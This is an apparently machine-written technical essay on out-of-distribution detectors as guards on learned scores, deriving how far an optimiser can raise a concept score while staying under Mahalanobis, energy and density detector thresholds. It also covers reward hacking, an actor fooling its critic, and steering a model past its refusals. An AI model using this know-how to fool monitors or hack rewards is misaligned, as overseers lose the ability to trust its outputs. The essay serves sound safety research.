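# Out-of-distribution detectors in activation space as targets of adversarial optimisation

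## Concept scores, their training support and the detector that guards it

An out-of-distribution (OOD) detector is a function that gives each input to a machine-learning system an unfamiliarity value and flags the input when that value passes a threshold. Engineers attach such detectors to neural networks because a network produces an output for any input, even one that resembles nothing in its training data, and the output looks no different in that case. Many detectors work in activation space, meaning that they compare the numbers the network computes internally for an input with those it computed on the training data. Researchers usually test detectors on unfamiliar inputs that nobody chose with the detector in mind, such as photographs of house numbers fed to a classifier of animals and vehicles. It is an open question how reliable the flag is when an attack, a training algorithm or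 an engineer picking the best of many designs instead searches for inputs that make a particular output as high as possible.

### Activations, scores and support

A neural network passes its input through a series of layers, each of which turns one list of numbers into another. The list that a given layer produces for an input $x$ is the activation, a vector written $h(x)$. Activation space is the space of all such vectors, and it commonly has hundreds or thousands of dimensions. Inputs that are alike for the purposes of the task tend to have activations that are close together, so two photographs of the same dog from different angles may have similar activations even if they share almost no pixel values.

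A concept score, $s(x)$, is a number taken from the network as a measure of how strongly the input has some property. In an image classifier, the natural choice is a class logit, the raw output for one class before conversion to probabilities. If the network has no output for the property, a researcher can fit a linear probe by gathering activations $h(x)$ from labelled examples (such as honest and deceptive statements) and finding a weight vector $w$ and an offset $b$ that separate the two groups. The score is then $s(x) = w \cdot h(x) + b$. A reward model is a whole network whose output serves as the score. Developers train it on people's choices between pairs of answers to predict how much people would like a new answer, then use its output to train language models.

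All of these scores come from a finite set of examples. The region of inputs that the examples cover is called the training support, and the labels constrain the score only inside it. Many functions agree on the training examples and differ elsewhere, just as two curves through the same ten points can diverge past the last one, and the training procedure may settle on one of them for reasons unrelated to the concept. With a linear probe, for example, moving an activation along $w$ raises the score at a constant rate without limit, even far outside the training support. Nobody has checked whether an activation with fifty times the usual score represents an extraordinarily deceptive statement, or any statement at all.

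### The most face-like image

This matters mainly to someone looking for the input with the highest score, rather than someone who only applies the score to ordinary inputs. That difference was central to an online argument about pictures of faces.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), wrote an essay on the fragility of human value. Yudkowsky argued that if a specification leaves out a single component such as boredom, the best future by that specification might be one perfect moment on repeat. Katja Grace (2022), in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, replied that human faces are fragile in the same sense, since a face without a nose no longer looks like a face, yet networks that learn from photographs do not leave out the nose. Grace found almost none of the portraits on thispersondoesnotexist.com, a site that displays machine-generated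 faces, blatantly misshapen, though one was made of neon green goo. On this view, a child who draws from memory may omit the nose, and a person who writes down human values from memory may omit boredom, but a system that learns from plenty of data should make neither error.

The participants credit Nate Soares, also of MIRI, with the objection that one should look at what the network produces when asked for "the faciest possible thing", rather than at typical portraits.

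One commenter called that confused. A face generator like the one behind the website turns a vector of random Gaussian numbers into an image, so the natural reading of "most face-like" is the image at the point of highest probability, produced by setting every number in the vector to zero. The commenter posted this image and described it as a perfectly normal human face. Searching for the image that maximises a classifier's face logit would give something stranger, but nobody uses a face generator that way.

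The reply was that the face logit is still the right comparison, because people want a learned measure of value in order to optimise it. Somebody who wants a really good essay wants the one that scores highest on a measure of essay quality. The most probable essay under a language model would be a single word or, after a correction for length, the same word repeated. A measure has to be far more reliable to find the best essay than to sort typical ones. If $p$ is the distribution of training examples and $s$ is the learned measure, good performance on $x$ drawn from $p$ is weak evidence about performance on the $x$ that maximises $s(x)$.

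A defender of the analogy accepted the distinction but argued that it did not undermine the analogy. Modern systems such as diffusion models, which build an image by removing noise step by step, combine a model of what images look like with a second model that judges the match to a description. They therefore sample from realistic images that fit the description, whereas the older DeepDream technique maximises a classifier's output alone and produces hallucinatory pictures. The defender argued that a system would produce good essays in the same way, by sampling from the essays that are good, and that a planner could choose its actions this way too.

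The commenter replied that this is still optimisation of a score, with a penalty for straying from typical images, and that the nightmare pictures return if the penalty is removed. The penalty also trades quality for typicality. Little quality is lost with faces, since a very good picture of a face is still a typical picture. The commenter predicted a much larger loss if a diffusion model were trained on every kind of image except those containing faces and then steered with a face classifier. It should then be very hard or impossible to get a face that isn't weird. Good plans for the future may be more like those missing faces, in that they do not resemble what people have done before. The defender thought the typical region could grow as the planner retrained on its own results and the judge improved alongside it, and pointed out that people plan for strange futures without much trouble.

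Another comment described a risk in actor-critic learning, in which an "actor" network chooses actions and a "critic" network estimates how good they are. If the human labels stop, the critic stops improving while the actor keeps training against it, and the actor can then drift towards behaviour that merely fools the critic. A second comment defended Grace's analogy, arguing that it was about whether learned models leave out important features, not about robustness, and that the record of machine learning supports it on that point. That seems the right reading of the essay, but it also means that the portraits cannot show what happens when someone maximises the score.

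On that point the two main disputants agreed more than they seemed to. Both expected that maximising a learned score without restraint would produce junk, and both thought that good results depend on something that keeps the search near familiar inputs. They disagreed about how much good a search restrained in this way could find. An OOD detector is one way to impose the restraint.

### Making an AI value its own concept

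In 2023, Steven Byrnes, who researches the safety of future AI with brain-like learning algorithms, described an approach that relies almost entirely on the concept score. The system first learns about the world until it understands the words "human flourishing". Its developers then find the neural activations that go with the concept, for instance by recording which units respond when a character in a video says the words. Finally, they edit the system's value function, the component that rates each thought as attractive or unattractive, to give those activations an extremely high value and perhaps everything else zero. The system then judges a plan by how strongly it activates the concept.

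Byrnes called this the least bad plan available but raised several objections. The activations might represent "a person saying the words 'human flourishing'", so researchers would need to study them further before relying on them. His more serious objection is that the concept is a set of associations fitted to the present world. A powerful planner that looks for the closest match might keep society in its current state, because any change would make the match worse. It might also prefer an endless computer game about simulated people to anything it could arrange with real ones.

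Stuart Armstrong calls the task of extending a concept sensibly to such unfamiliar cases concept extrapolation. Episode *18* of the AXRP podcast (2022), an interview with Armstrong, illustrates it with the concept of mass after one learns special relativity, and with a hot-dog classifier that meets a novel combination of sausage and bread. Physics could settle how to extend the concept of mass, but no comparable procedure exists for flourishing. Byrnes suspects that people overlook this because, when they ask whether a strange scenario counts as flourishing, they consult their own moral reactions, so the concept seems to apply to any case. A machine applying its learned pattern has no access to those reactions.

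Critics have answered that current language models already judge unfamiliar moral cases rather well. Byrnes responded that science-fiction scenarios are familiar to a model trained on the internet, which is full of science fiction and people's opinions about it. In other settings too, training support can be much wider than it looks, so good performance on inputs that seem exotic to a person is weak evidence of good performance outside that support.

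Byrnes also sketched a monitor that would watch for signs that the system has reached an edge case. The learned value estimates might show wide variance, separate evaluators might diverge in new ways, the system's prediction errors might swing between positive and negative, or its world model might settle into a state of very low prior probability. Byrnes was cautiously optimistic about recognising edge cases but had no good answer about what to do with them. The simplest response is to treat every flagged plan as bad. But if nearly every plan is flagged, the system does nothing useful, and its developers will turn the caution down until it does. Nobody will then know whether the remaining caution is enough. Byrnes has since become more pessimistic about the plan. According to a summary of *New version of “Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety”*, the conclusion of the revised series on brain-like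 AI makes the design of reward functions a research priority.

A detector is still appealing as a guard because repairing the score itself would require labelled examples from regions of activation space that nobody has sampled yet. A detector needs only familiar data, adds little computation when run alongside the network, and gives people a simple basis for deciding whether to use a result or discard it and ask a human. It would also help in language-model training, where a model can learn to raise the reward model's output without giving better answers, a failure known as reward hacking.

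### What the detector measures

Let $d(x)$ be the unfamiliarity value and $t$ the threshold, so that the detector flags $x$ when $d(x) > t$. Three families of detector recur in the literature on activations:

- A Mahalanobis detector measures the distance from an activation to the mean of the training activations, in units of standard deviation and with a correction for correlations between dimensions.
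- A density detector fits a probability model to the training activations and flags activations that are improbable under it.
- An energy detector uses only the classifier's logits and flags inputs for which they are low overall, since the energy score is minus the logarithm of their summed exponentials.

People usually choose $t$ by fixing the false positive rate, the share of familiar inputs that the detector wrongly flags. Suppose ten familiar photographs get the values 0.5, 0.8, 1.1, 1.3, 1.6, 1.9, 2.2, 2.6, 3.1 and 4.7. With $t = 4$, the detector flags one of the ten, a false positive rate of 10%. If four unfamiliar photographs get the values 2.4, 3.8, 5.2 and 6.0, the detector flags two of them and misses the other two.

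Researchers also use AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which does not depend on the threshold. It is the chance that the detector ranks a random unfamiliar input above a random familiar one. The example has 40 such pairs. The unfamiliar photograph at 2.4 outranks seven familiar ones, the one at 3.8 outranks nine, and the other two outrank all ten, which makes 36 of 40, or 90%. Guessing gives 50%, and a lower figure means that the detector usually ranks familiar inputs above unfamiliar ones.

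This detector has an AUROC of 90%, but it misses half of the unfamiliar photographs at its working threshold. The AUROC depends on those four photographs as much as on the detector. If a search produced only unfamiliar inputs with the value 2.4, the same detector would catch none of them, and its AUROC on them would be 70%. If the value were 1.0, the AUROC would be 20%.

### Maximising a score under guard

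The problem for an optimiser, meaning any process that searches for inputs, outputs or policies with a high score, now has a compact form:

$$\max_x \; s(x) \quad \text{subject to} \quad d(x) \le t$$

In practice people often replace the hard limit with a penalty, whose weight $\lambda > 0$ sets the price of unfamiliarity:

$$\max_x \; s(x) - \lambda\, d(x)$$

Any solution $x^*$ of the penalty problem also solves the constrained problem with threshold $t = d(x^*)$, because an input with a higher score and no greater unfamiliarity would also have done better in the penalty problem. The converse does not always hold. For some thresholds, no value of $\lambda$ leads to the constrained solution. In practice, a large enough gain in score can offset any amount of unfamiliarity under a penalty, whereas a hard limit excludes every input above the threshold regardless of score and does not reward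 inputs for staying well below it.

Let $c(x)$ be the degree to which $x$ really has the property, and let $e(x) = s(x) - c(x)$ be the error in the score. Maximising $s$ maximises $c + e$, so it favours inputs whose score is too high. The guard succeeds if $e(x)$ is small for every input that the optimiser can find with $d(x) \le t$. A false positive rate is measured on familiar inputs, and an AUROC is an average over a preassembled collection. Neither bounds the worst-case error within the threshold, and the optimiser's result can be close to that worst case.

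How serious the gap is depends on what information the search receives. An oblivious optimiser optimises the concept score with no information about the detector. It returns one result, which the detector checks, and if the check fails, the operators discard the result and stop. This is the easiest setting for the detector because nothing specifically pushes the search towards regions the detector misses, though the search might still reach one.

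Very often, though, the operators want a usable result. They run the same oblivious search, collect many candidates, discard those the detector flags and keep the highest-scoring survivor. This arrangement is less safe because the choice among candidates now depends on the detector's verdict, even though the search itself never uses the detector. Together, the search and filter form a detector-aware optimiser, which is one whose objective or selection step includes the detector's value or verdict.

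Some arithmetic shows the effect. Suppose a search returns 10,000 candidates, of which 1,000 are exploits: they lack the property and still outscore every genuine example. Suppose also that the detector catches 99% of exploits, which would be an excellent result in an ordinary test. About ten get through. Each of them has a higher score than any genuine candidate, so the operators pick one of the ten. In general, if the detector misses each exploit with probability $m$ and the search finds $k$ of them, at least one survives with probability

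$$1 - (1 - m)^k$$

With $m = 0.01$, this probability is about 10% for ten exploits, 63% for a hundred and more than 99.99% for a thousand. A search that finds more exploits is therefore more likely to get one past the detector, even though the detector's error rate per candidate stays the same.

The formula assumes that misses are independent, but exploits from a single search often resemble one another. In the extreme case, the detector catches all of them or none, so the filter fails with probability $m$ no matter how many there are. This is a reason for hope about filtering, but a weaker one if the operators respond to a batch with no survivors by changing the settings and rerunning the search until something passes, since each new batch is another chance for a miss. Lowering the threshold catches more exploits but also discards more genuine candidates, and the unusually good ones may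 be among the first discarded, which is the same trade of quality for typicality as in the argument about faces.

When the objective includes the detector's value, the search can look for inputs the detector misses instead of coming across them by chance. If the score and the detector are both differentiable, a program can use their gradients to find small changes to $x$ that raise $s(x)$ and lower $d(x)$. Without access to the formulas, it can still try changes and keep those that help. This can happen without an attacker, as in Byrnes's cautious system, which is designed to mark down every plan that sets off the edge-case monitor and so makes the monitor's verdict part of the value the planner uses to choose. How much such a search can inflate the score depends on the shape of the region where $d(x) \le t$ and on how steeply the score rises across it.

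## How far a score can rise inside a Mahalanobis boundary

Maximising a linear concept score under the hard limit set by a Mahalanobis detector has an exact solution. The solution follows from the shape of the detector's boundary, which depends on how engineers build it.

### Building the detector

Lee, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks*, start from a trained classifier and leave its weights alone. For every training example they record the activation $z = h(x)$ at the last layer before the logits, and they average these within each class $c$, which has $N_c$ examples:

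$$\mu_c = \frac{1}{N_c} \sum_{i:\, y_i = c} z_i$$

They then compute a single covariance matrix for all $N$ examples. It records how widely activations spread around their own class mean, and which coordinates vary together:

$$\Sigma = \frac{1}{N} \sum_c \sum_{i:\, y_i = c} (z_i - \mu_c)(z_i - \mu_c)^\top$$

The unfamiliarity value of a new activation is its squared distance to the nearest class mean:

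$$D^2(z) = \min_c D_c^2(z), \qquad D_c^2(z) = (z - \mu_c)^\top \Sigma^{-1} (z - \mu_c)$$

Because $D^2$ uses the inverse of $\Sigma$, a deviation of 2 adds 4 to $D^2$ in a direction where familiar activations have a standard deviation of 1, but only 0.25 where the standard deviation is 4. Researchers commonly choose the threshold $t$ on $D^2$ to give a false positive rate of 5%.

If the activations of each class are Gaussian and all classes share one covariance matrix, Bayes' rule gives class probabilities of exactly the form that a softmax classifier computes. Lee and colleagues inferred that a trained classifier's activations might be distributed this way, which motivated their use of the Mahalanobis distance. The inference is loose, since other distributions are compatible with the same classifier, but the detector worked. On a network trained on CIFAR-10 (small photographs in ten classes)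 and tested against photographs of house numbers, the plain distance had an AUROC of 93.9%, against 89.9% for a baseline that used the classifier's highest class probability. Combining distances from several layers and nudging the input slightly to lower its distance before measuring it together raised the AUROC to 99.1%. The nudge uses the same gradient that a detector-aware optimiser would use.

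### Why the distance works on natural data

Kamoi and Kobayashi (2020), in *Why is the Mahalanobis Distance Effective for Anomaly Detection?*, doubted the shared covariance and looked for another explanation of why the distance works. They split the 512-dimensional activations of a CIFAR-10 classifier into principal components, which are uncorrelated directions ordered by how much the training data vary along them. The first nine classified images with 94.1% accuracy, as good as all 512, but the other 503 gave only 20.5%. For detecting house numbers, however, those 503 had an AUROC of 94.05%, slightly better than the full distance, while the first nine had 88.09%. A single Gaussian that ignored the classes also matched the original detector.

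So the detector's success here depends little on what the classifier has learned about its classes. Unfamiliar images deviate in directions where familiar images barely vary, and dividing by the small variance there turns a slight deviation into a large distance.

House numbers are easy to tell from animals and vehicles. Ren, Fort and colleagues (2021), in *A Simple Fix to Mahalanobis Distance for Improving Near-OOD Detection*, studied a harder case, with CIFAR-100 as the familiar data and CIFAR-10, a similar set of photographs with different classes, as the unfamiliar data. The two sets differed in the 120 directions of highest variance and looked alike in the rest, whose many contributions swamped the difference. The fix was to fit one more Gaussian to all the training data regardless of class, with mean $\mu_0$ and covariance $\Sigma_0$, and to subtract the distance to it:

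$$D_{\text{rel}}^2(z) = \min_c D_c^2(z) - (z - \mu_0)^\top \Sigma_0^{-1} (z - \mu_0)$$

Linderman, Chen and Linderman (2025) explain in *A Bayesian Nonparametric Perspective on Mahalanobis Distance for Out of Distribution Detection* that this relative distance is, up to a constant, twice the logarithm of a density ratio. The distance is high when the background Gaussian fits the activation better than any class Gaussian does. In the CIFAR-100 test, using it instead of the plain distance raised the AUROC from 74.9% to 81.0%. With a large pretrained network fine-tuned on the familiar data, the plain distance did slightly better, with an AUROC of 94.4% compared with 93.1%.

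Most later refinements improve how the detector fits the training activations. Müller and Hein (2025), in *Mahalanobis++*, divide each activation by its length before computing means, covariance and distances. Across 44 ImageNet classifiers, the average share of unfamiliar images missed at a 5% false positive rate fell from 42.5% to 34.9%. *Improving Out-of-Distribution Detection via Dynamic Covariance Calibration* (2025) addresses outlying training activations, which can stretch the covariance towards unfamiliar points and make those points look close. Kim and Yoon (2026), in *MahaVar*, add the variance of an activation's distances to the class means, because a familiar input tends to be near one mean and far from the others. They report the best average results on ImageNet among the methods they compared. All these results come from unfamiliar images that had not been optimised to evade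 detection.

### The highest score inside the boundary

Take a linear score $w \cdot z$, leaving out the constant offset, and a single class with mean $\mu$. The problem becomes simple after a change of coordinates, $u = \Sigma^{-1/2}(z - \mu)$. In the new coordinates, familiar activations have a standard deviation of 1 in every direction and no correlations, and $D^2$ is the ordinary squared length of $u$. The boundary is therefore a sphere of radius $\sqrt{t}$, and the score is

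$$w \cdot z = w \cdot \mu + (\Sigma^{1/2} w) \cdot u$$

For a given length of $u$, the last term is greatest when $u$ points in the same direction as $\Sigma^{1/2} w$. The highest score that the detector lets through is then

$$\max_{D^2(z) \le t} w \cdot z = w \cdot \mu + \sqrt{t}\,\sqrt{w^\top \Sigma w}$$

and the activation that attains it is

$$z^* = \mu + \sqrt{t}\, \frac{\Sigma w}{\sqrt{w^\top \Sigma w}}$$

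The factor $\sqrt{w^\top \Sigma w}$ is the standard deviation of the score among familiar activations, so an optimiser can raise the score up to $\sqrt{t}$ standard deviations above its mean without setting off the detector. With several classes, the permitted region is a set of identically shaped ellipsoids, one around each class mean, and the score can rise highest in the ellipsoid of the class with the highest mean score.

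The size of $\sqrt{t}$ depends on the number of dimensions. Suppose the activations are Gaussian with 512 dimensions. Each rescaled coordinate then adds 1 to $D^2$ on average, so $D^2$ has a mean of 512 and a standard deviation of $\sqrt{2 \times 512} = 32$. Almost all familiar activations therefore lie in a thin shell far from the mean. A false positive rate of 5% puts the threshold $t$ near 566, which lets the optimiser raise the score by $\sqrt{566} \approx 23.8$ standard deviations. The highest score among a million familiar activations would be a little under 5 standard deviations above the mean.

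The gap arises because nearly all of a familiar activation's squared distance comes from random variation in other directions. The activation has about one unit of squared distance in each of 512 directions, including the concept direction. An optimiser that controls the whole activation can set the other 511 coordinates to zero and put all 566 units allowed by the threshold into the concept direction. Tightening the threshold hardly helps, because the shell of familiar activations is so thin. A detector strict enough to flag half of all familiar inputs would still allow 22.6 standard deviations in the concept direction.

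An optimiser may have less control than that. Suppose it starts from a typical activation, with $D^2 = 512$, and can only add a multiple of the concept direction. The random variation in the other coordinates doesn't change, so a gain of $g$ standard deviations must satisfy $512 + g^2 \le 566$, which limits $g$ to about 7.3. If the optimiser can also shrink the other coordinates by a tenth, their share of $D^2$ falls to about 415 and the possible gain rises to 12.3.

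| Dimensions | Typical $D^2$ | Threshold at 5% | Gain, whole activation | Gain, concept direction only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 18.3 | 4.3 | 2.9 |
| 100 | 100 | 124 | 11.2 | 4.9 |
| 512 | 512 | 566 | 23.8 | 7.3 |
| 2,000 | 2,000 | 2,105 | 45.9 | 10.3 |

The gains are in standard deviations of the score. All these numbers come from algebra and an idealised distribution, not from measurements on a real network.

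"Concept direction" here means $\Sigma w$, the direction that raises the score most per unit of Mahalanobis distance. Adding $w$ itself, as a simpler method might, can be much less efficient. If familiar activations have a standard deviation of 10 along one axis and 1 along another, and $w$ weights the two equally, moving along $w$ raises the score only a fifth as much as moving the same distance along $\Sigma w$.

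In Kamoi and Kobayashi's result, house numbers are detectable because their activations stray from the mean in directions where familiar data vary little. An optimised activation can raise the score without straying in those directions. In the formula for $z^*$, multiplying by $\Sigma$ scales each part of the displacement by the variance in that direction, so the optimum moves mainly where familiar data vary a lot. It stays close to the mean in the low-variance directions unless $w$ puts very heavy weight on them.

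A high score can be correct, and some evidence about the restricted search comes from engineers who use it deliberately. Activation steering changes a language model's behaviour by adding a vector to its activations while it runs. *In-Distribution Steering* (Vogels, Wong and colleagues, 2025) takes the largest step along a fixed concept direction that keeps the Mahalanobis distance below the 95th percentile for examples of the target behaviour. The squared distance is quadratic in the step size, so the quadratic formula gives this step. If the line never enters the permitted region, the method takes the step that comes closest to it.

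One experiment tested whether steering could make a small model, Gemma-2-2B, answer requests it would normally refuse. Steering within the boundary converted a net 92% of the responses that had lacked the target behaviour, and the text remained coherent. A rival method, which picks the step to reach a target score and ignores distance, converted 1% and produced strings of broken words. This favours the boundary, but a small fixed step with no distance check did just as well on this task (93%), so the small step size may explain much of the success. The distance was also measured in a reduced space that kept only 40% of the variance, so movement in the directions left out goes unmeasured.

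### The refined distances under the same search

The refinements that improve detection on natural data do not necessarily lower the ceiling, and two of them can remove it.

In the relative variant, the background covariance $\Sigma_0$ equals $\Sigma$ plus the covariance of the class means. With $K$ classes, the means span at most $K - 1$ dimensions. The remaining directions can be chosen so that the two distances grow at the same rate along them and cancel. For ten classes in 512 dimensions, that leaves at least 503 directions in which an activation can move arbitrarily far without changing $D_{\text{rel}}^2$. A linear score that rises along any of them has no maximum inside the boundary. The exceptions are scores built entirely from the directions that separate the classes, such as differences between the logits of an ideal Gaussian classifier, and a probe for an unrelated concept would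 almost certainly not be one of them.

This agrees with Ren and colleagues' finding that subtracting the background distance reduced the contribution of the later dimensions to nearly zero. The subtraction was meant to do this, and it is harmless if unfamiliar inputs differ from familiar ones only in the remaining dimensions. It is less clear whether an attacker can exploit the gap through real inputs, since Fort (2022) found in *Adversarial vulnerability of powerful near out-of-distribution detection* that the relative distance was harder to defeat with small pixel changes than the plain one. Running the plain distance alongside it would restore the $\sqrt{t}$ ceiling with little overhead.

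Mahalanobis++ divides each activation by its length, so the distance is the same for $z$, $2z$ and $100z$. If the concept score is still computed from the raw activation, an optimiser can raise it without limit by lengthening any unflagged activation with a positive $w \cdot z$. Müller and Hein normalised because they found that images with short activations, such as plain black ones, otherwise tended to pass as familiar whatever they showed. But the raw distance did penalise very long activations. Computing the score from the normalised activation too would stop it from exceeding the length of $w$.

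An optimiser can also exploit the variance term in MahaVar, but to a lesser extent. In the evenly spaced arrangement of class means that Kim and Yoon use for their analysis, a search for a high class logit would move an activation outwards along its own class direction. This increases its distance from the other classes more than from its own, which raises the variance of the distances across classes, and MahaVar scores higher variance as more in-distribution.

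### How much the idealisation matters

Real activations are often far from Gaussian. Müller and Hein compared the activations of SwinV2-B, an image classifier, with samples from the fitted Gaussians. The sampled vectors had tightly concentrated lengths, whereas the lengths of the real activation vectors varied widely within and between classes and had heavy tails. One vision transformer, trained with a careful mix of data augmentation and regularisation, came close to the Gaussian pattern.

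The $\sqrt{t}$ formula holds even if the activations are not Gaussian, because it uses only the shape of the boundary. The average squared distance is also 512 for any distribution, provided that each training activation is measured from its own class mean. The spread around that average can change, however, and the threshold changes with it. If the squared distances are more spread out than in the Gaussian case, their 95th percentile will usually lie above 566, which gives the optimiser more room to raise the score.

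Differences between classes can also help the optimiser. Linderman and colleagues compared the covariance matrices of the 1,000 ImageNet classes and found that they differ more than sampling noise would explain. If a class has half the pooled standard deviation along the concept direction, a gain of 23.8 pooled standard deviations equals 47.6 of the class's own standard deviations.

Engineers don't know the true covariance either. Maciejewski, Walkowiak and Szyc (2022), in *Out-of-distribution Detection in High-dimensional Data Using Mahalanobis Distance*, fitted Gaussians to simulated data and found that fresh points from the same distribution lay much further out than the training points. With 2,000 dimensions and 5,000 training points, the detector could recognise outliers only at distances above 62, compared with 50 for 20,000 training points. If the covariance were known exactly, the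 threshold would be about 46, so the shortage of data in the first case increases the distance available to the optimiser by roughly a third. Pooling the covariance across classes helps because the estimate then uses more data.

The assumption most likely to overstate how far the optimiser can raise the score is that it can choose the activation directly. It actually chooses an input, and there may be no input that produces $z^*$. For example, the last-layer activations in many image classifiers are averages of non-negative numbers, so no input can produce a $z^*$ with negative coordinates.

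*Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective* (2026) proves that steering a language model almost surely leads to internal states that no prompt can produce. Jiang and Haghtalab's *On Surjectivity of Neural Networks* (2025) proves that many modern architectures, including GPT-style transformers, can almost always produce any output vector from some input. The two results are compatible because the second allows arbitrary continuous inputs, while prompts supply only a discrete set. Jiang and Haghtalab also stress that the existence of an input does not mean anyone can find it efficiently.

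Neither theorem establishes how far an optimiser can raise the score inside a detector's boundary. The score and the distance both change continuously, so an activation close to $z^*$ would do nearly as well as $z^*$ itself. *Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective* leaves the distance between steered activations and those of natural prompts to future work. The 23.8 is therefore best read as an upper limit for this linear case, and experiments are needed to find how close a real search gets to it.

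Real concept scores may also be non-linear, particularly when they come from a later layer than the one the detector uses. The best direction then depends on the current activation. *Kernelized Activation Steering* (2026) handles such scores by recomputing the gradient at every step and following it along a curved path, with an optional penalty for moving away from the starting activation. For a linear score, the method reduces to adding a fixed vector.

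If the score is non-linear, the optimiser can gain less than the formula predicts, because the score levels off, or more, because it steepens away from the training data. If the score never rises faster than $L$ per unit of Mahalanobis distance, it can rise by at most $L\sqrt{t}$ from its value at the class mean. But $L$ has to hold throughout the permitted region, including the parts near the mean where there are no training examples. Extrapolating the model's behaviour from small steps is also risky. *Towards Understanding Steering Strength* (2026) notes that very strong steering can degrade a model's performance.

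### A lower limit and a cap on the score

Since familiar activations occupy a thin shell, a detector could flag activations that are too close to the mean as well as those that are too far away. This would catch some attacks, such as Fort's, which pushed an unfamiliar image down to a squared distance of about 600 on a network whose familiar images typically lie near 1,000.

However, a lower limit does not exclude $z^*$, which lies exactly on the outer boundary. Its distance of 566 is a little high for a familiar activation but within the normal range. Adding a lower limit can even increase the highest gain. If engineers keep the total false positive rate at 5% and split it evenly between the two limits, the permitted band runs from about 451 to 577, and the highest gain rises from 23.8 to 24.0. Keeping the upper limit at 566 avoids this but flags more familiar inputs. A lower limit is mainly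 useful against an optimiser whose objective penalises distance, because it settles well inside the shell, but even that optimiser could add random variation to return to the band without lowering its score.

A cap on the concept score limits the optimiser's gain more directly. If the detector also flags every activation whose score is more than 4 standard deviations above the mean, the gain cannot exceed 4 standard deviations. On Gaussian data, the cap would wrongly flag only about one familiar input in 30,000.

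Like a stricter threshold, the cap discards unusually good results along with the exploits. An exploit that scores 3.9 still passes, and it outranks nearly every genuine example. The cap limits the winning score but doesn't ensure that the winner has the property.

Engineers also have to know in advance which score to cap. They cannot cap every linear score at 4, because an activation's Mahalanobis distance $D$ is the largest number of standard deviations by which it differs from the mean in any direction. Capping every score at 4 would therefore require $D^2 \le 16$, while familiar activations have $D^2$ near 512. Every ordinary photograph is about 22.6 standard deviations from the mean along the direction that points towards it. Such a deviation is unusual only if the direction was chosen beforehand, and the direction cannot be determined from $D$ alone.

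## Energy scores and density estimates under optimisation

A Mahalanobis detector accepts a bounded region around each class mean, so a linear concept score has a maximum there. The region an energy detector accepts is unbounded. If the concept score is one of the classifier's own logits, raising it also makes the detector rate the input as more in-distribution. Density detectors usually accept a bounded region, but their density values depend on the coordinates used.

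### The energy score

Liu, Owens and colleagues (2020), in *Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection*, proposed the energy score as a replacement for the classifier's highest class probability. For a classifier with logits $f_1, \dots, f_K$, it is

$$E(x) = -\log \sum_{i=1}^{K} e^{f_i(x)}$$

Engineers have to fit nothing but the threshold, because the classifier has already computed the logits.

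The softmax function turns logits into class probabilities using only the differences between them, so it discards their overall level, which energy keeps. In one of the paper's examples, a CIFAR-10 image and an image of a house number had highest class probabilities of 1.0 and 0.99, but energies of -11.19 and -7.11. Across six unfamiliar datasets, switching from the highest probability to energy cut the average share of unfamiliar images missed at a 5% false positive rate from 51% to 33%. The average AUROC rose only from 90.9% to 91.9%, and it fell on the house-number and texture datasets.

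Liu and colleagues attribute the low energy of familiar inputs to how classifiers learn. Each training step raises the logit of the correct class and lowers the others. If a small step could change one example's logits freely, it would lower that example's energy whenever the correct class already had more than half of the probability. But the training loss doesn't determine the energy's level. Adding 5 to every logit lowers the energy by 5 and leaves the class probabilities, and therefore the loss, unchanged.

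*Your Classifier is Secretly an Energy Based Model* (2019) reinterprets a classifier's logits as defining an unnormalised density over inputs. Energy is then the negative log of this density, up to a constant. But ordinary classification training doesn't fit the density, so low energy doesn't guarantee that an input is common.

The energy score can fail badly even without an optimiser. *SABRE* (Wisell and Sekeh, 2026) tested several detectors on a single pretrained image encoder. Energy had an AUROC of 98.5% when the familiar data were everyday photographs and the unfamiliar data were pictures of plants and animals. Its AUROC fell to 43.6% when the familiar data were five types of colorectal tissue and the unfamiliar data were other tissue types, so it tended to rank the unfamiliar tissue as more familiar than the familiar tissue. The Mahalanobis distance scored 93.1% and 79.6% on the same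 two tests.

### Raising a logit clears the flag

Suppose the concept score is the logit $f_k$. Differentiating the energy gives

$$\frac{\partial E}{\partial f_k} = -\frac{e^{f_k}}{\sum_i e^{f_i}} = -p_k$$

where $p_k$ is the softmax probability of the class. Since $p_k$ is always positive, raising $f_k$ with the other logits fixed always lowers the energy.

A detector for a three-class classifier might flag any input with an energy above -3. It would then flag an input with logits (1, 1, 0), which has an energy of -1.86. Suppose an optimiser raises the first logit to 6 without using the detector's score. The detector stops flagging the input once the logit passes 2.8, and the energy ends at -6.01. The energy falls by about 0.42 per unit of logit at the start and 0.99 at the end.

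The other logits need not stay fixed for this to work. A sum of $K$ positive terms is at least as large as its largest term and at most $K$ times as large, so

$$-\max_i f_i - \log K \;\le\; E \;\le\; -\max_i f_i$$

With a threshold of -3, every input with a concept logit above 3 passes, whatever its other logits are. The detector therefore sets no upper limit on the concept score. Lowering the threshold to -10 only means that the optimiser has to raise the concept logit above 10.

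The energy can rise partway through the optimisation. If an optimiser starts from a photograph with a dog logit of 12 and stops when the cat logit is the largest, at 8, the energy has gone from about -12 to about -8, and a detector with a threshold of -9 flags the result. Pushing the cat logit past 9 clears the flag. An attack that only needs a wrong answer may stop before that point, whereas maximising the cat logit means continuing to raise it.

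*TriScore* (Gursoy and Mansard, 2026) tested attacks of the first kind, using ten methods to make small changes to familiar ImageNet photographs that caused a misclassification, without regard to any detector. Energy's average AUROC for telling the altered photographs from clean ones ranged from 55% to 70% across four classifiers. On ResNet-50, its AUROC was 73% for a single-step attack and about 44% for two many-step attacks, as expected if longer attacks push the new logit past the level of the old one. But on RegNet, the same attacks gave values from 71% to 73%. The experiment also tests the derivative only indirectly, since none of the attacks tried to maximise a chosen logit.

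### When the concept score is a separate probe

The argument is about logits. If the concept score is a linear probe $w \cdot z$ on the last layer's activation $z$, the effect on energy depends on how the probe and the logits move together. Let each logit be $f_i = v_i \cdot z$, leaving out offsets. A small step along $w$ then changes the energy in proportion to

$$-\sum_i p_i\, (v_i \cdot w)$$

If $w$ points roughly the same way as the weights of the likely classes, the step lowers the energy. If it points the opposite way, the energy rises and the detector may flag an oblivious optimiser. If $w$ is orthogonal to all the class weights, the energy doesn't change.

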